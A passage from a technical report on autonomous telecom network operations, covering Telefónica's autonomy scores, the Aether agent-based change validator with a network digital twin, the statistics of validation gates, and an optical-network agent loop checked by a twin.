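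The last part of the programme is probably the hardest, because it includes the domains and processes that have lagged so far, even though Telefónica needs to gain only about 0.12 of a level a year after 2025, compared with about half a level a year until then. The 2030 target is an average of 4, which requires every box to reach Level 4 if no box scores above 4. An average of 3.75 would allow an eighth of the total weight to remain at Level 2, with the rest at Level 4.

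### A high average and a slow repair

Suppose an operator has five domains at Level 4 and its telco cloud at Level 2, and gives the cloud 10% of the weight. Its average is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8,

which would beat Telefónica's target for 2028.

Suppose a server in the cloud starts to fail at three in the morning, slowing the part of the 5G core that runs on it. The core's software detects the problem within a minute and traces it to the server in two more. The remedy is to move the affected program to another server, but the cloud domain is at Level 2, so a person has to make that choice. The engineer on call takes 25 minutes to read the alert, log in and decide. The move takes three minutes and the final check two. Customers wait 33 minutes in total, and 25 of those come from the cloud domain, which has only a tenth of the weight.

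Improving another domain would raise the average without shortening the repair. If mobile access had 25% of the weight and reached Level 5, the average would rise to 4.05, but the repair would still take 33 minutes. Changing the weights would also change the score. With the cloud weighted at 20%, the original network would score 3.6 instead of 3.8. An outsider therefore needs the weights and the separate domain scores to interpret an average. For a repair that crosses several domains, the lowest level among them is more informative than the average.

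### What the 12 Level 4 use cases do

Telefónica ended 2025 with 12 Level 4 use cases, all of which it describes as fully operational. It had reported two in June, according to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025). Telefónica assigns two of the 12 to planning, five to deployment and five to operations. The table groups them instead by what they mainly do.

| Main function | Use cases |
|---|---|
| Plan or design capacity | Fractal and Fractal II (Brazil), customer fibre planning (Spain), transmission planning (Germany) |
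| Analyse the network or its faults | NetOptimizer, an operations assistant, fault correlation at customer level (all Germany) |
| Check or carry out changes | NetCheck for software changes, NetCheck for configuration (both Spain), 5G core upgrades without interrupting service (Germany) |
| Repair faults | Unstable router interfaces (Spain), virtualised 5G core (Brazil) |

Only the two systems in the last row clearly detect and repair faults on a live network by themselves. NetOptimizer, one of the others, is a digital twin of O2 Germany's transport network. It simulates the failure of individual links, among thousands, to find where traffic would pile up. Telefónica says it has cut analysis time by 80% and capacity problems by 40%. These results are useful, but they come from better planning and don't show that software can safely repair the network unsupervised.

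By September 2026, the count had risen to 15, about 3% of the more than 500 AI use cases in production. This share is compatible with an average autonomy level above 3 because the average covers network processes, not AI projects. In October 2025, TelcoTitans' *'Being Level 4'* had described the group's autonomy as existing only in pockets.

### From an engineer's objective to a network design

Vivo, Telefónica's Brazilian company, uses Fractal to design the links between mobile sites and the rest of its network. The process begins when engineers enter their objectives, requirements and constraints. Telefónica's *Automating Network Capacity Creation with AI* describes the steps that follow:

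1. A clustering algorithm finds regions where sites are similarly dense, so that a city and a rural district get different treatment.
2. A second algorithm assigns the sites to hubs. It keeps existing hubs where it can and adds one only when a group grows past a set threshold.
3. A third algorithm decides which sites to connect. It uses as few links as it can while still providing backup routes, and limits how many sites can share a ring.
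4. A standard shortest-path algorithm chooses the fibre routes, weighing new cable against cable already in the ground.

The main check is part of the design process, in which Fractal keeps the alternative fibre routes between sites fully separate so that one cut cannot break both. Vivo's backbone engineering manager says projects that took 60 days on average now take less than a week.

Fractal's Level 4 rating covers the planning and creation of the transmission network. The published steps end with a design, which crews still have to build. A poor design could waste a lot of money, but engineers have time to notice it before any traffic depends on it. Telefónica does not explain who approves the finished design or how often engineers alter it.

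### From an anomaly to a repaired 5G core

Vivo's other well-documented system works on equipment already carrying traffic. Vivo's 5G core runs as software on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical servers, so a problem in a server can look like a problem in the core. When the self-healing program detects abnormal performance in a core function, it compares events in the software with events in the machines it runs on, looks for the root cause and chooses a repair.

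Telefónica's *One more step towards autonomous networks* describes three levels of action, which the system applies progressively depending on how complex the failure is. After each action, the system checks whether the function has recovered and, if not, moves to the next level. Nobody approves the individual steps. The system has cut the average repair time for this type of incident by 30 minutes.

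This program crosses the boundary between core and cloud that delayed the repair in the example above. But Telefónica does not say what the three levels are. A mild action might restart one program, and a stronger one might rebuild a virtual machine or move it elsewhere. Telefónica also does not publish the original repair time, so the 30 minutes could be most of the delay or a small part of it. It gives no figures for wrong diagnoses or for repairs that made matters worse, and it states no limit on how many machines the program may act on at once. Such a limit matters because if the program misdiagnoses a fault, its first repair will fail and it may then try a more forceful one.

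Engineers at Telefónica still define the intent, set the rules and oversee the system's behaviour, according to Gamero Tinoco in *Autonomous Networks, AI, and Advanced Automation*. For the 5G core, however, Telefónica does not specify when the program escalates a problem to an engineer.

The Spanish repair loop handles router interfaces that repeatedly switch on and off, which engineers call flapping. The program groups these events by pattern and applies a remedy suited to each group. It has a clearer stopping point, because it can block the port and start the process for a field repair if it cannot fix the fault. Telefónica's *Intelligent automation for flapping* reports a 70% reduction in the effect on services and says that the company is extending the loop to the whole IP network. Blocking a port stops the instability but also removes capacity, so the program would need to confirm that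 the other links can carry the traffic. Telefónica does not describe such a check.

NetCheck, also in Spain, validates work on routers. It checks the health of the equipment and the state of the network before and after a change, stores a snapshot each time, and recommends or decides whether to proceed or roll back. Telefónica's *NetCheck* lists a check on customers' services as coming soon. Without it, a router might pass both existing checks even though a service that depends on it has stopped working.

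### Comparing operators' claims

TM Forum introduced a common evaluation tool in 2024, and Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analyses the results. Forty-five operators have used the tool to assess themselves in at least one scenario, and TM Forum has validated and published around 40 evaluations from 13 of them. As with Rakuten's score, validation does not test how the network performs.

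| Operator | Score | What the score covers | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | 3.42 | Average of all domains and processes in three countries | Telefónica, using an adapted TM Forum method |
| China Mobile in Henan and Guangdong | 4.0 | Fault management in the IP network | The operator, validated by TM Forum |
| AIS, Thailand | 3.8 | Fault management in the RAN | The operator, validated by TM Forum |
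| Vodafone | 3.4 | Fault and incident management across domains | Vodafone and the consultancy Capgemini, using TM Forum's method |

The Vodafone figure comes from GSMA's *Making autonomous networks real* (2026). The table does not rank the operators, because each can choose which scenarios to submit. China Mobile's 4.0 covers one kind of work in one domain, and Telefónica might well score as high if it submitted only its best scenario. Bain finds that the early leaders began with the easier scenarios. Counting every domain and application, Bain puts most operators at Level 1 to 2, below the Level 2 or 3 that the NGMN Alliance reports.

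The weakest category in Bain's data is change management, which covers adjustments to equipment and settings, including upgrades. It averages 1.9, against 3.9 for the strongest categories. Bain attributes the low scores to old support systems and the difficulty of combining data across suppliers and departments. Telefónica's NetCheck and its 5G core upgrades deserve attention because they automate work that most operators still find difficult.

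Deutsche Telekom is harder to place. TelecomTV's *Agentic AI “not even a teenager”* calls it a pioneer in AI agents but notes that real deployments are still few. This assessment covers one technology, so it can't be compared with a score for a whole network.

Press coverage can overstate these claims further. Full autonomy is Level 5, but Fierce Network's *Op-Ed* counted Vivo, China Mobile and Tsinghua University in Beijing as having "fully autonomous" networks because they had reached Level 4. The Vivo system it described covered only the transport and backhaul parts of the 5G network, and the radio network was to be added later.

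Trials also need to be distinguished from everyday operation. Telstra, in Australia, moved important applications away from failed infrastructure within minutes in a live telecommunications cloud, but Red Hat, which supplied software for the work, calls it a proof of concept. Telefónica is also still testing rApps that Ericsson provides as a service. In June 2026, it announced that its planned "Agentic NOC", an operations centre built around AI agents, is part of a programme of joint innovation projects. Neither the tests nor the plan shows how Telefónica's live network runs today. Across the industry, most operators are still piloting AI agents, according to *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, 2026).

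### Whether to aim for Level 4 everywhere

The NGMN Alliance's 2026 roadmap is less sweeping than Telefónica's. The alliance expects operators to move to Level 4 over the next few years, each choosing the scenarios with the best economic return, and it sets no target for an average. An executive at Sofrecom, a subsidiary of the French operator Orange, said more bluntly that "we don't want to be Level 4 everywhere", according to TelcoTitans' *Pragmatic Orange picks its way towards ‘high-value’ network autonomy*.

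Selective automation avoids spending money on tasks that people already do cheaply and well. Telefónica's broader approach works better when a repair crosses domains, since one manual step can hold up all the automatic ones. A sensible compromise would be to choose valuable end-to-end repairs first and then automate every domain they depend on. Both approaches need groundwork. Philippe Ensarguet, a software engineering executive at Orange, argues that agents depend on good automation, which depends on good data and infrastructure. Only 15% to 20% of Orange's network functions were cloud-native, meaning built to run on modern cloud systems, when TM Forum interviewed him for *Why Orange is treading carefully with agentic AI*. Seccomandi similarly recommends techniques other than agents for operators between Levels 1 and 2, where Bain places most operators.

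### Earning autonomy in stages

Ensarguet proposes starting with AI that assists engineers, then letting it act under supervision, then within limits, and finally across several domains. Tomás (2026) reports in *Prioritise AI outcomes over agent numbers, says Orange* that the reason for these stages is that people learn at each one and must come to trust the software before giving it more freedom. Ensarguet also wants evidence that using the AI changed a decision, that the decision improved an operational result, and that the result benefited the business.

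Tom Foottit of Cisco, which makes network equipment, says in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* that most of the company's customers are similarly cautious and want to validate a recommendation before they implement it. Checking a bad recommendation takes an engineer some time, but applying it automatically may interrupt customers' service. The operator can also record the recommendations that engineers reject and use them to decide the limits of the software's authority.

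The NGMN Alliance would extend this to systems already capable of Level 4. Operators would first run them under human oversight, effectively at Level 3, or as a "canary" on a small part of the network. An agent that performed well would gain responsibility, and engineers would keep a kill switch to shut it down in an orderly way. But the alliance warns that an agent that keeps learning may no longer meet the standard it was certified to.

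While engineers supervise the software and filter out its bad proposals, nobody sees what those proposals would have done to the network or how the software would have reacted to the results. An operator can also read too much into a run of successes, as Rogers did before its 2022 outage in Canada.

A more basic objection is that the autonomy level does not measure safety. Suppose a repair program handles 1,000 faults a year and chooses the wrong remedy for ten of them. If an engineer reviews each repair and catches all ten, none reaches the network. If the operator then removes the approval step, the operator's autonomy score can rise even though the program has not improved and ten wrong repairs a year now go through. A board that follows the score should therefore also ask how many actions were harmful, how far the effects of each one spread and how long the rollback took.

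Telefónica publishes other results besides its autonomy level, including shorter repairs and fewer disruptions. These are evidence that some of its loops help on average, but they don't measure how bad the rare failures are. The NGMN Alliance suggests judging agents by the accuracy of their decisions, the success rate of their changes and their false positives, but the industry has not yet agreed on how to measure or certify trustworthiness.

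## Aether: checking a change on a digital twin before people approve it

Researchers at Cisco and at Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecommunications operator, built Aether, a system in which AI agents test a proposed change on a digital twin and write a report. People then decide whether to make the change, so Aether is decision support, even though agents do most of the work.

### How operators approve changes

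*Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) starts from the process most large operators already follow. An engineer records the intent of a change in a ticketing system, works out which devices and services it could affect, and writes a test plan. A change advisory board, usually of senior colleagues, reviews all three. If the board agrees, an engineer writes the new configuration, known as the change candidate, and tests and corrects it until it passes. The board then uses the results to decide whether the change can go live.

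Carofiglio (2025) says in *Agentic AI and NetDevOps* that this process usually takes three weeks or more. Much of the work is manual, and it involves several teams and tools that do not share data.

Swisscom had such a process, including tests in a physical laboratory, when a routine change to its routing caused an outage. *Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lab tests missed a side effect on a dependent service. The configuration also failed to copy a route's metric, the value routers use to compare paths, and this created a forwarding loop.

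Such a loop needs two routers that each seem to work properly. Suppose routers R1 and R2 both connect the core of the network to an aggregation network, which gathers traffic from local sites. Each has a path to a customer through the aggregation network with a metric of 50, and they can reach each other through either network with a metric of 10. (These values are invented.) R1 announces the customer's route to the core. If the announcement includes R1's metric, R2 calculates a metric of 60 for the path through R1 and keeps its own path, which has a metric of 50.

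If the cost is missing and counts as zero, R2 calculates a cost of only 10 for the path through R1 and sends the customer's traffic there. R2 also announces this route back to the aggregation network, again at zero cost. R1 then calculates a cost of 10 for the path through R2, replaces its own path with that one and sends the traffic to R2. The packets go back and forth between the two routers until they expire. A test of either router alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

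### How the twin is built

The first part of Aether's twin is a map of the network. At regular intervals, Aether collects configurations, routes, link states and performance measurements, either from the devices or from a controller that has already gathered them. Manufacturers describe the same settings in different ways, so Aether converts this data to a format based on OpenConfig, a set of vendor-neutral data models.

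Aether stores the map as a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. The base layer has a node for each device. Other layers hold each device's interfaces, routing, performance, original configuration text and access lists, the rules for what traffic it lets through. Connections in the graph link a device to its own settings or link settings on different devices, such as two routing tables that exchange routes.

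The layers matter because the configurations of a large network are too long for a language model to read at once. An agent can check whether someone has altered a router by comparing configuration files. To find out whether one server can reach another, it also needs to know what routes the devices have learned and how they forward packets, as AI Engineer's *Testing Network Changes with Agents and a Knowledge Graph* (2025) explains.

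The map works much like the version control that programmers use. A snapshot records the network at one moment. To test a change, Aether copies the latest snapshot, adds the proposed configurations and uses Batfish, an open-source analysis program, to calculate the new routes and forwarding tables. It can then compare the two snapshots to look for differences that the engineer did not intend. The snapshot of the present network can draw on measured data, but the proposed network does not exist yet, so its snapshot depends heavily on Batfish's model.

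A test result can also go out of date. Suppose two engineers test their changes against Monday's snapshot and the first change goes live on Tuesday. The second engineer's results then describe an outdated network. Aether keeps a digital fingerprint of every layer on every device, so it can detect whether the first change affected anything the second one depends on. If so, it repeats the affected tests. However, an emergency repair or a broken link may not appear on the map until the next data collection.

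The second part of the twin is a set of tools that run on the snapshots. A query to the graph can check that both ends of each link accept packets of the same maximum size. Batfish checks for loops, unreachable destinations and unintended effects of access lists. NS-3 and RouteNet estimate whether services will still meet their performance targets, and Diffy checks for settings that break the usual pattern.

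This design resembles the reference architecture in *Network Digital Twin (NDT)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force that is not a candidate for an internet standard. The architecture divides a twin into a data repository, a set of models and a management component. In one of the document's examples, an inner loop tries remedies on the twin until one works, and an outer loop applies that remedy to the network. In Aether, people take the place of the outer loop. A related draft, *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), adds AI agents and a way for people to approve or stop the agents' actions.

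### Types of network verification

No single tool can reproduce a whole network exactly, so engineers have to trade fidelity against scale. The table uses Auge and colleagues' ratings, except for learned predictors, which they count as a kind of simulation.

| Method | What it runs | Fidelity | Scale | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Rules for how routers should behave | Low to medium | High | Unsupported features, congestion |
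| Simulation | An imitation of protocols, queues and traffic | Medium | Medium | Quirks of the manufacturer's software |
| Learned predictor | A neural network trained on examples | Depends on the training data | High | Conditions unlike the examples |
| Emulation | The manufacturer's software on ordinary servers | High | Low | Hardware faults, rare timing problems |
| Physical replica | Real equipment | Highest | Lowest | Anything outside the replica |

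**Formal models** can check every possible packet without sending any. Testing packets one at a time would be impractical, because IPv4 alone has more than four billion possible destination addresses. Header space analysis, a technique from 2012, treats a packet's header as a string of bits and a group of headers as a region in the space of all such strings. It models each device as a function that maps a region arriving at one port to the regions leaving through the others. A program then follows these regions from device to device. If part of a region keeps returning to the same device, there is a loop, and if part of it disappears on the way, the network is dropping those packets.

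Batfish extends this kind of analysis to networks that engineers have not built yet. It reads the configurations, models how the routers would exchange routes, and searches the resulting forwarding tables. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish can analyse networks with thousands of devices within minutes.

A proof of this kind applies to the model, and the model can be wrong. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, tried Batfish on 1,500 configurations from Google's live routers, and it could not process any of them because they used unsupported features. In a test with three routers in a row, Batfish ignored one router's address because the address line came before the command that allows the port to have an address, so it concluded that the second router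 could not reach the first. The manufacturer's software accepted the same configuration and delivered the packets.

That mistake would have caused a false alarm, but a similar one could hide a real fault. The problem extends beyond Google's network, which may be unusually demanding. Krentsel and colleagues also surveyed 30 network engineers, and 74% of those who knew about verification tools named missing features or protocols as a major barrier to using them. Batfish's developers look for such gaps by comparing its predictions with tables from real routers when they take on a new network and periodically afterwards. Batfish's *Validating the validator* (2020) concedes that the models are imperfect, but points out that people who check configurations also make mistakes.

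**Simulation** accounts for traffic. Batfish can show that a path exists, but not whether it will be congested at eight in the evening. A simulator such as NS-3 models the queues and the flows passing through them, which takes a lot of computing on a large network.

**Learned predictors** are a faster alternative. RouteNet is a neural network that estimates delay and packet loss from a communications network's layout, routes and traffic. In *RouteNet* (2019), it took about a tenth of a second to make predictions for all 39,800 paths in a 200-node network.

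The twin's accuracy depends on its training data. *RouteNet-Fermi* (2022) reports an average error of 11% for delay on a physical test network. *RouteNet-Gauss* (2025) describes a later version trained on a hardware test network. On recorded real traffic, this version's error for average delay was 13%, against 35% for RouteNet-Fermi. For the 99th percentile of delay, which reflects the slowest packets, the errors were 30% and 166%. A twin that predicts typical delay fairly well may therefore be too inaccurate to support a guarantee about the worst delays.

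Emulation avoids most of the modelling by running the manufacturer's actual router software. Krentsel and colleagues copied a 30-router part of Google's network, with configurations as complex as the originals and millions of recorded routes. The copy took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three minutes to settle after they loaded the configurations and routes. In other tests, they ran up to 1,000 emulated devices on a cluster of 17 machines.

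Emulation still misses faults in the forwarding chips. Some routing outcomes depend on which message arrives first, and each run shows only one outcome. Testing combinations of failures by emulation is also slow. A network with 1,000 links has 499,500 pairs of links that could fail together, and at three minutes a pair, one emulated network would need almost three years to test them all.

**Physical replicas** behave most like the real network, but operators can afford to copy only a small part of it. Swisscom's laboratory tests still failed to reveal the routing fault. Carofiglio suggests using formal models to check the whole network and emulation to test the part that a change could affect. Aether does not include emulation yet, but its developers plan to add it.

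### One routing change and five agents

Carofiglio and colleagues describe how Aether, which they call the Agentic Network Validator, handled the change that had caused Swisscom's outage.

1. An engineer opens a ticket asking to let R1 and R2 exchange routes between the core and aggregation networks. The assistant agent reads the ticket and passes work to the other agents.
2. The impact assessment agent looks beyond R1 and R2 to the devices and services that depend on them. It estimates possible downtime and effects on performance.
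3. The test planner writes a list of tests with the result expected from each. For this change, a good plan checks that traffic still arrives from end to end, that the routers are exchanging routes, and that the metrics will prevent loops.
4. An engineer, or separate automation software, writes the configuration. Aether's agents do not write it.
5. The test executor copies the current snapshot, adds the new configuration and chooses a tool for each test. Here the tests fail, and the agent attaches a report to the ticket.
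6. The Swisscom and Cisco team corrects the configuration using details from the report. All the tests pass on the second run.
7. People review the evidence and decide whether to make the change.

The fifth agent, the query agent, turns the other agents' questions into database queries. In a demonstration involving a firewall rule, it looked for a server's address in the device's properties, found none, and then tried the device's interfaces.

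Batfish, not the language models, checks whether the routes form a loop. The models choose which queries to run in Batfish and interpret the results. This is a sensible division of labour, but even a sound tool gives false reassurance if an agent runs the wrong query.

The approval step also depends on how clearly the agents explain their evidence. Carofiglio shows a report from an earlier version on a plan to take a router out of service for maintenance, where the test was to confirm that no traffic would pass through the router. A query found traffic on it, a reachability test then found no flows passing through it, and the agent recorded a success. This could be correct if the query result was for the network before the change and the reachability result was for the network after it. The excerpt doesn't make clear whether this was so, and an engineer would need to know before approving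 the work.

### What the evaluation found

Auge and colleagues tested Aether on eight synthetic scenarios. Six covered firewall rules, access lists, the maintenance of a router with a faulty backup path, mismatched packet sizes, the migration of a virtual network, and a link move that broke a performance target. The other two were a routing loop and a "black hole", where traffic disappears because a router has no route for it.

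A network expert prepared the scenarios with help from generative AI. Each included a sound and a faulty version of the change, and three rewordings of the request. The researchers repeated the tests ten times to see whether the answers were consistent. A language model also scored each agent's work against reference answers, but the figures below only measure whether at least one test failed when Aether checked a faulty change.

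They then replayed two past incidents from a large internet provider on a laboratory copy of its network. The copy had 25 routers and more than 30,000 lines of configuration. It had far fewer devices than the live network but kept its design and policies. They do not name the provider, but two of them work at Swisscom, and the first incident closely matches the Swisscom outage.

The second incident involved a summary route, a single announcement that covers many smaller groups of addresses. Engineers moved the summary to a new router that did not have the routes the summary covered. The core split traffic between the old router and the new one, so half of the flows were lost. A simple connectivity test had an even chance of using the working path and passing.

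| Result | Eight synthetic scenarios | Routing loop | Summary route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes caught | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of flagged changes that were faulty | 64% | 57% | 90% |
| Experts' requirements covered in an average run | Not reported | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Average time | 3.7 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

The 100% detection rate comes only from the two replayed incidents. In the synthetic tests, Aether caught every faulty change in six scenarios and 90% in a seventh, but only 60% when the fault was in a backup path. This weakness is worrying because a broken backup path causes no trouble until the main path fails and the operator needs the backup.

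Coverage is the share of the experts' requirements that at least one of Aether's tests addressed. Together, the runs covered every requirement, but individual runs missed some. For example, a quarter of the runs on the routing loop had no end-to-end connectivity test. The experts also wrote the requirements knowing what the incident investigations had found. High coverage therefore shows that the agents can produce the tests an expert would want in hindsight, which is easier than anticipating an unfamiliar fault.

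Aether's six or seven minutes are not directly comparable with the three weeks because they cover only analysis and testing. The three weeks include writing the configuration, waiting for laboratory time and getting approval from the board.

The false alarms are a bigger problem than the 64% figure suggests. Half of the synthetic changes were faulty. If Aether caught 94% of those and 64% of its flags were correct, it must also have flagged a fraction f of the sound changes, where

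0.94 / (0.94 + f) = 0.64.

This gives f of about 0.53, so Aether flagged roughly half of the sound changes. Auge and colleagues trace many false alarms to tests that needed data missing from the map. In the replayed incidents, most false alarms came from the query agent, which wrote faulty queries or misread the results. The share of correct flags rises to 89% if they count only the test aimed at the main fault in each scenario, but an engineer with a new change does not know which test that is.

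Some of these errors may be easy to fix. All five agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the much stronger models released since then would probably write better queries. But they would not supply data missing from the map or add features that Batfish lacks.

Features missing from the digital twin may matter most. Aether's developers extended Batfish to handle, among other things, route exchange between parts of a network and summary routes, which are the features involved in the two replayed incidents. The agents also needed written guidance on how protocols interact. The replays therefore show that Aether can catch these faults once its developers have modelled the relevant behaviour. A harder test would use incidents that happened after the tools and guidance were finished. The 2022 Rogers and 2026 US air traffic control incidents, covered in a later section, show how much damage an unchecked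 interaction can do.

### What zero misses can prove

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a small trial finds no harmful side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) shows how to calculate the highest rate of harm reasonably compatible with such a result.

Suppose a checker misses a fraction m of all faults. The chance that it catches n independent faults in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, set this chance to 5% and solve for m:

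m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With two incidents, both caught, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%. A checker that missed 78% of faults would still catch both incidents about one time in twenty. Aether is probably much better than that, and the synthetic tests support this, but the two replays alone cannot establish it.

For larger samples, the bound is close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30.

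| Different faults caught, with no misses | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Running the same incident ten times shows whether the agents are consistent on that fault, but it reveals little about other faults, so it does not provide ten cases for this purpose. The cases also have to resemble the faults the operator will meet in future. For example, testing the agents on three hundred mistyped access lists would show almost nothing about how they handle routing loops.

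### The arithmetic of a gate

An operator could also use a twin like Aether's as a validation gate, as on the optical network described in a later section. The gate's value depends on both its accuracy and how many of the changes it checks are faulty.

Suppose an operator makes 10,000 changes, of which 1% are faulty. The gate catches 95% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Of the 100 faulty changes, it stops 95 and lets five through. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 sound changes. The table compares this case with one that has ten times as many changes, and with one where the gate has the error rates from Aether's synthetic tests.

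| | 10,000 changes | 100,000 changes | 10,000 changes at Aether's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes caught | 95 | 950 | 94 |
| Faulty changes missed | 5 | 50 | 6 |
| Sound changes flagged | 198 | 1,980 | About 5,200 |
| Share of flagged changes that are faulty | 32% | 32% | 2% |

The first gate is clearly worth having because it prevents 95 of the 100 faults. But two out of three flags are false alarms, because sound changes far outnumber faulty ones. The effect is stronger in the last column. When half of the test changes were faulty, 64% of Aether's flags were correct. If a more realistic 1% were faulty, only about 2% of its flags would be correct, and engineers would soon learn to ignore them.

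Human approval does little to catch the five missed faults. They are among 9,707 changes that passed, about one in every 1,900, and their reports show no failed tests. A reviewer would have to find the problem some other way, such as by knowing about a dependency missing from the twin.

These figures also assume that each change goes through the gate once. Aether's agents may plan and carry out the tests differently each time, so a faulty change that fails one run may pass the next. In the backup-path scenario, Aether missed the fault in 40% of runs. If the runs were independent and an engineer submitted the same faulty change three times, it would have a 78% chance of passing at least once. The operator could require a change to pass all three runs, which would cut the chance of a miss to about 6% but raise the share of sound changes flagged in that scenario from about 30% to 66%.

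As the number of changes grows, so do the faults the gate misses and the flags engineers must check. Google already makes thousands of configuration changes a day to its wide-area network, according to Krentsel and colleagues, and faster testing may encourage operators to make more. With 100,000 changes, the same gate misses 50 faults instead of five. If an engineer takes half an hour to check each flag, the work rises from about 147 hours to 1,465, which is most of a working year for one person.

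To keep the number of missed faults at five, the gate would have to catch 99.5% of them. By the rule of three, the operator would need to test it on about 600 different faulty changes without a miss to support that figure. Writing better changes would also reduce missed faults. If only 0.1% of the 100,000 changes were faulty, the original gate would again miss five. It would still flag about 2,000 sound changes, so engineers would have almost as many false alarms to check as before.

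## An optical network agent whose actions must pass the twin first

Aether's agents test changes, but people decide whether to make them. In *Experimental Demonstration of Autonomous Class Aware Optimization*, Lawson, Purkayastha and colleagues (October 2026) gave that decision to a digital twin in an optical experiment on commercial equipment. AI agents proposed new settings for a fibre network, the twin checked each proposal, and a controller applied the ones that passed. Engineers set the aim in advance and received alerts, but they did not approve individual changes.

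### Light, noise and error correction

One optical fibre can carry dozens of channels, each on its own wavelength of light. At a junction, a switch called a ROADM (reconfigurable optical add-drop multiplexer) sends each wavelength along its route. The light fades as it travels, so amplifiers along the way boost it by an amount called the gain.

Every amplifier also adds noise. Engineers express the strength of the signal relative to the noise in decibels. At 10 dB the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, at 20 dB it is a hundred times as strong, and each extra 3 dB roughly doubles the ratio. Sending stronger light into the fibre raises the signal relative to the amplifier noise, but it also makes the channels distort themselves and one another. Sun (2026) explains in *Digital Twins, AI and Autonomous Optical Networks* that this distortion, called nonlinear noise, grows with the cube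 of the power. Doubling the power therefore doubles the signal but multiplies the nonlinear noise by eight. The signal-to-noise ratio is highest at the power where amplifier noise is twice the nonlinear noise.

Noise makes the receiver misread some bits. In forward error correction, the transmitter adds redundant bits that the receiver uses to repair these errors. This works as long as the raw error rate stays below a limit, which was about 2.7% in this experiment, judging by its logs. Above the limit, damaged data gets through. A channel can therefore weaken for a long time without customers noticing and then fail after a small further loss of quality. Engineers call the weakening a soft failure. The margin is the difference, in decibels, between a channel's current quality and the minimum quality at which error correction works.

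Operators can leave a wide margin to allow for ageing equipment. Lawson and colleagues want to run some channels with almost no margin and adjust them as conditions change. This gets more data through the same fibre but leaves less room for errors in the twin.

### From a request to a new setting

The loop begins with an instruction in ordinary language, for example to adapt the modulation format if a soft failure occurs. A format with fewer bits in each symbol, or pulse of light, tolerates more noise.

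1. A supervisor agent interprets the instruction and passes the work to two other agents.
2. A shared toolbox supplies live telemetry, including error rates, noise at each node, channel powers and amplifier gains.
3. One agent compares the raw error rate with a threshold of four standard deviations above its normal average. The agent starts looking for a new setting when the rate reaches about 80% of the error-correction limit.
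4. An algorithm picks a candidate setting and estimates how the error rate will develop. A language model then approves, defers or rejects the candidate.
5. The twin checks an approved candidate against the amplifiers' gain limits, the required margin and the error-correction threshold. If the candidate fails, the agents try again until they find one that passes.
6. The configuration agent turns the setting into device commands, and the network controller carries them out.

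The twin's check matters because the language model may approve a change on weak grounds. In one logged case, it approved a new mode while rating its own confidence at 50%.

However, the twin checks whether a proposal is physically sound, not whether it matches the engineer's request. If the supervisor agent confuses two channels, the twin may approve a sound setting for the wrong one. Small language models make such mistakes often enough to matter. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control*, gave agents 410 tasks on real optical equipment. Agents using large online models completed 98.8% of the tasks on average. Agents using five locally run models averaged 65.4%, and the worst of these completed 7.1%.

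Lawson and colleagues also used a small model, with eight billion parameters, but trained it further on optical material. Limiting such a model to a few commands can make it much more reliable. In *Experimental Demonstration of Local AI-Agents for Lifecycle Management and Control Automation*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model of similar size to choose among five predefined commands and fill in their details, and report that it interpreted requests with 100% accuracy.

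### What happened on the testbed

The testbed had eight ROADM nodes connected in a mesh. The 630 km test path carried two channels with different service agreements. The Gold channel had to keep its data rate and a high margin, while the Bronze channel could run with no margin and slow down when necessary.

To imitate an ageing fibre, the researchers increased the signal loss at one node from 0 to 12 dB in steps of 0.2 dB. They held each step for five to ten minutes, so the full sequence would take five to ten hours.

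As the loss grew, the system first slowed the Bronze channel, which freed part of the spectrum. It then used this space to move the Gold channel to a more robust mode at the same data rate. Later, when the twin estimated Gold's probability of failure at 85%, the system moved Gold to a third mode and left Bronze unchanged. Gold still carried 300 gigabits per second, but with a sparser format and 92 billion symbols per second instead of 84 billion.

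The logs record a soft failure on Gold at 20:33:30 and the resulting change to Bronze at 20:35:24, almost two minutes later. That is fast enough for a fibre that degrades over hours or years, but too slow for a sudden fibre cut.

The experiment shows that the whole loop can work on real equipment and protect the more important service. It provides much weaker evidence that the twin is useful as a validation gate, because Lawson and colleagues do not report how often the twin rejected a proposal. If it never rejected one, the agents may have made only good proposals, or the twin may have approved bad ones. The experiment also included no run without the twin and no comparison with a simple rule that selects a slower mode at 80% of the limit.

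The only baselines concern the language models. The researchers trained three models on telemetry and technical standards and compared each with its original version. The chosen model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.9% to 64.1%, but the model became better at predicting text. It also scored 96.1% on the researchers' own questions about optical networks, though answering questions is a different skill from controlling a network.

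A more direct test would submit known bad settings to the twin and count how many it blocks. By the rule of three, it would have to block about 300 different ones without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%. On a testbed, the researchers could also apply some of the rejected settings to see whether they fail.

### What a 2.2 dB margin is worth

Engineers combine the two kinds of noise into one measure, the generalised signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR):

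1/GSNR = 1/SNR(noise) + 1/SNR(nonlinear).

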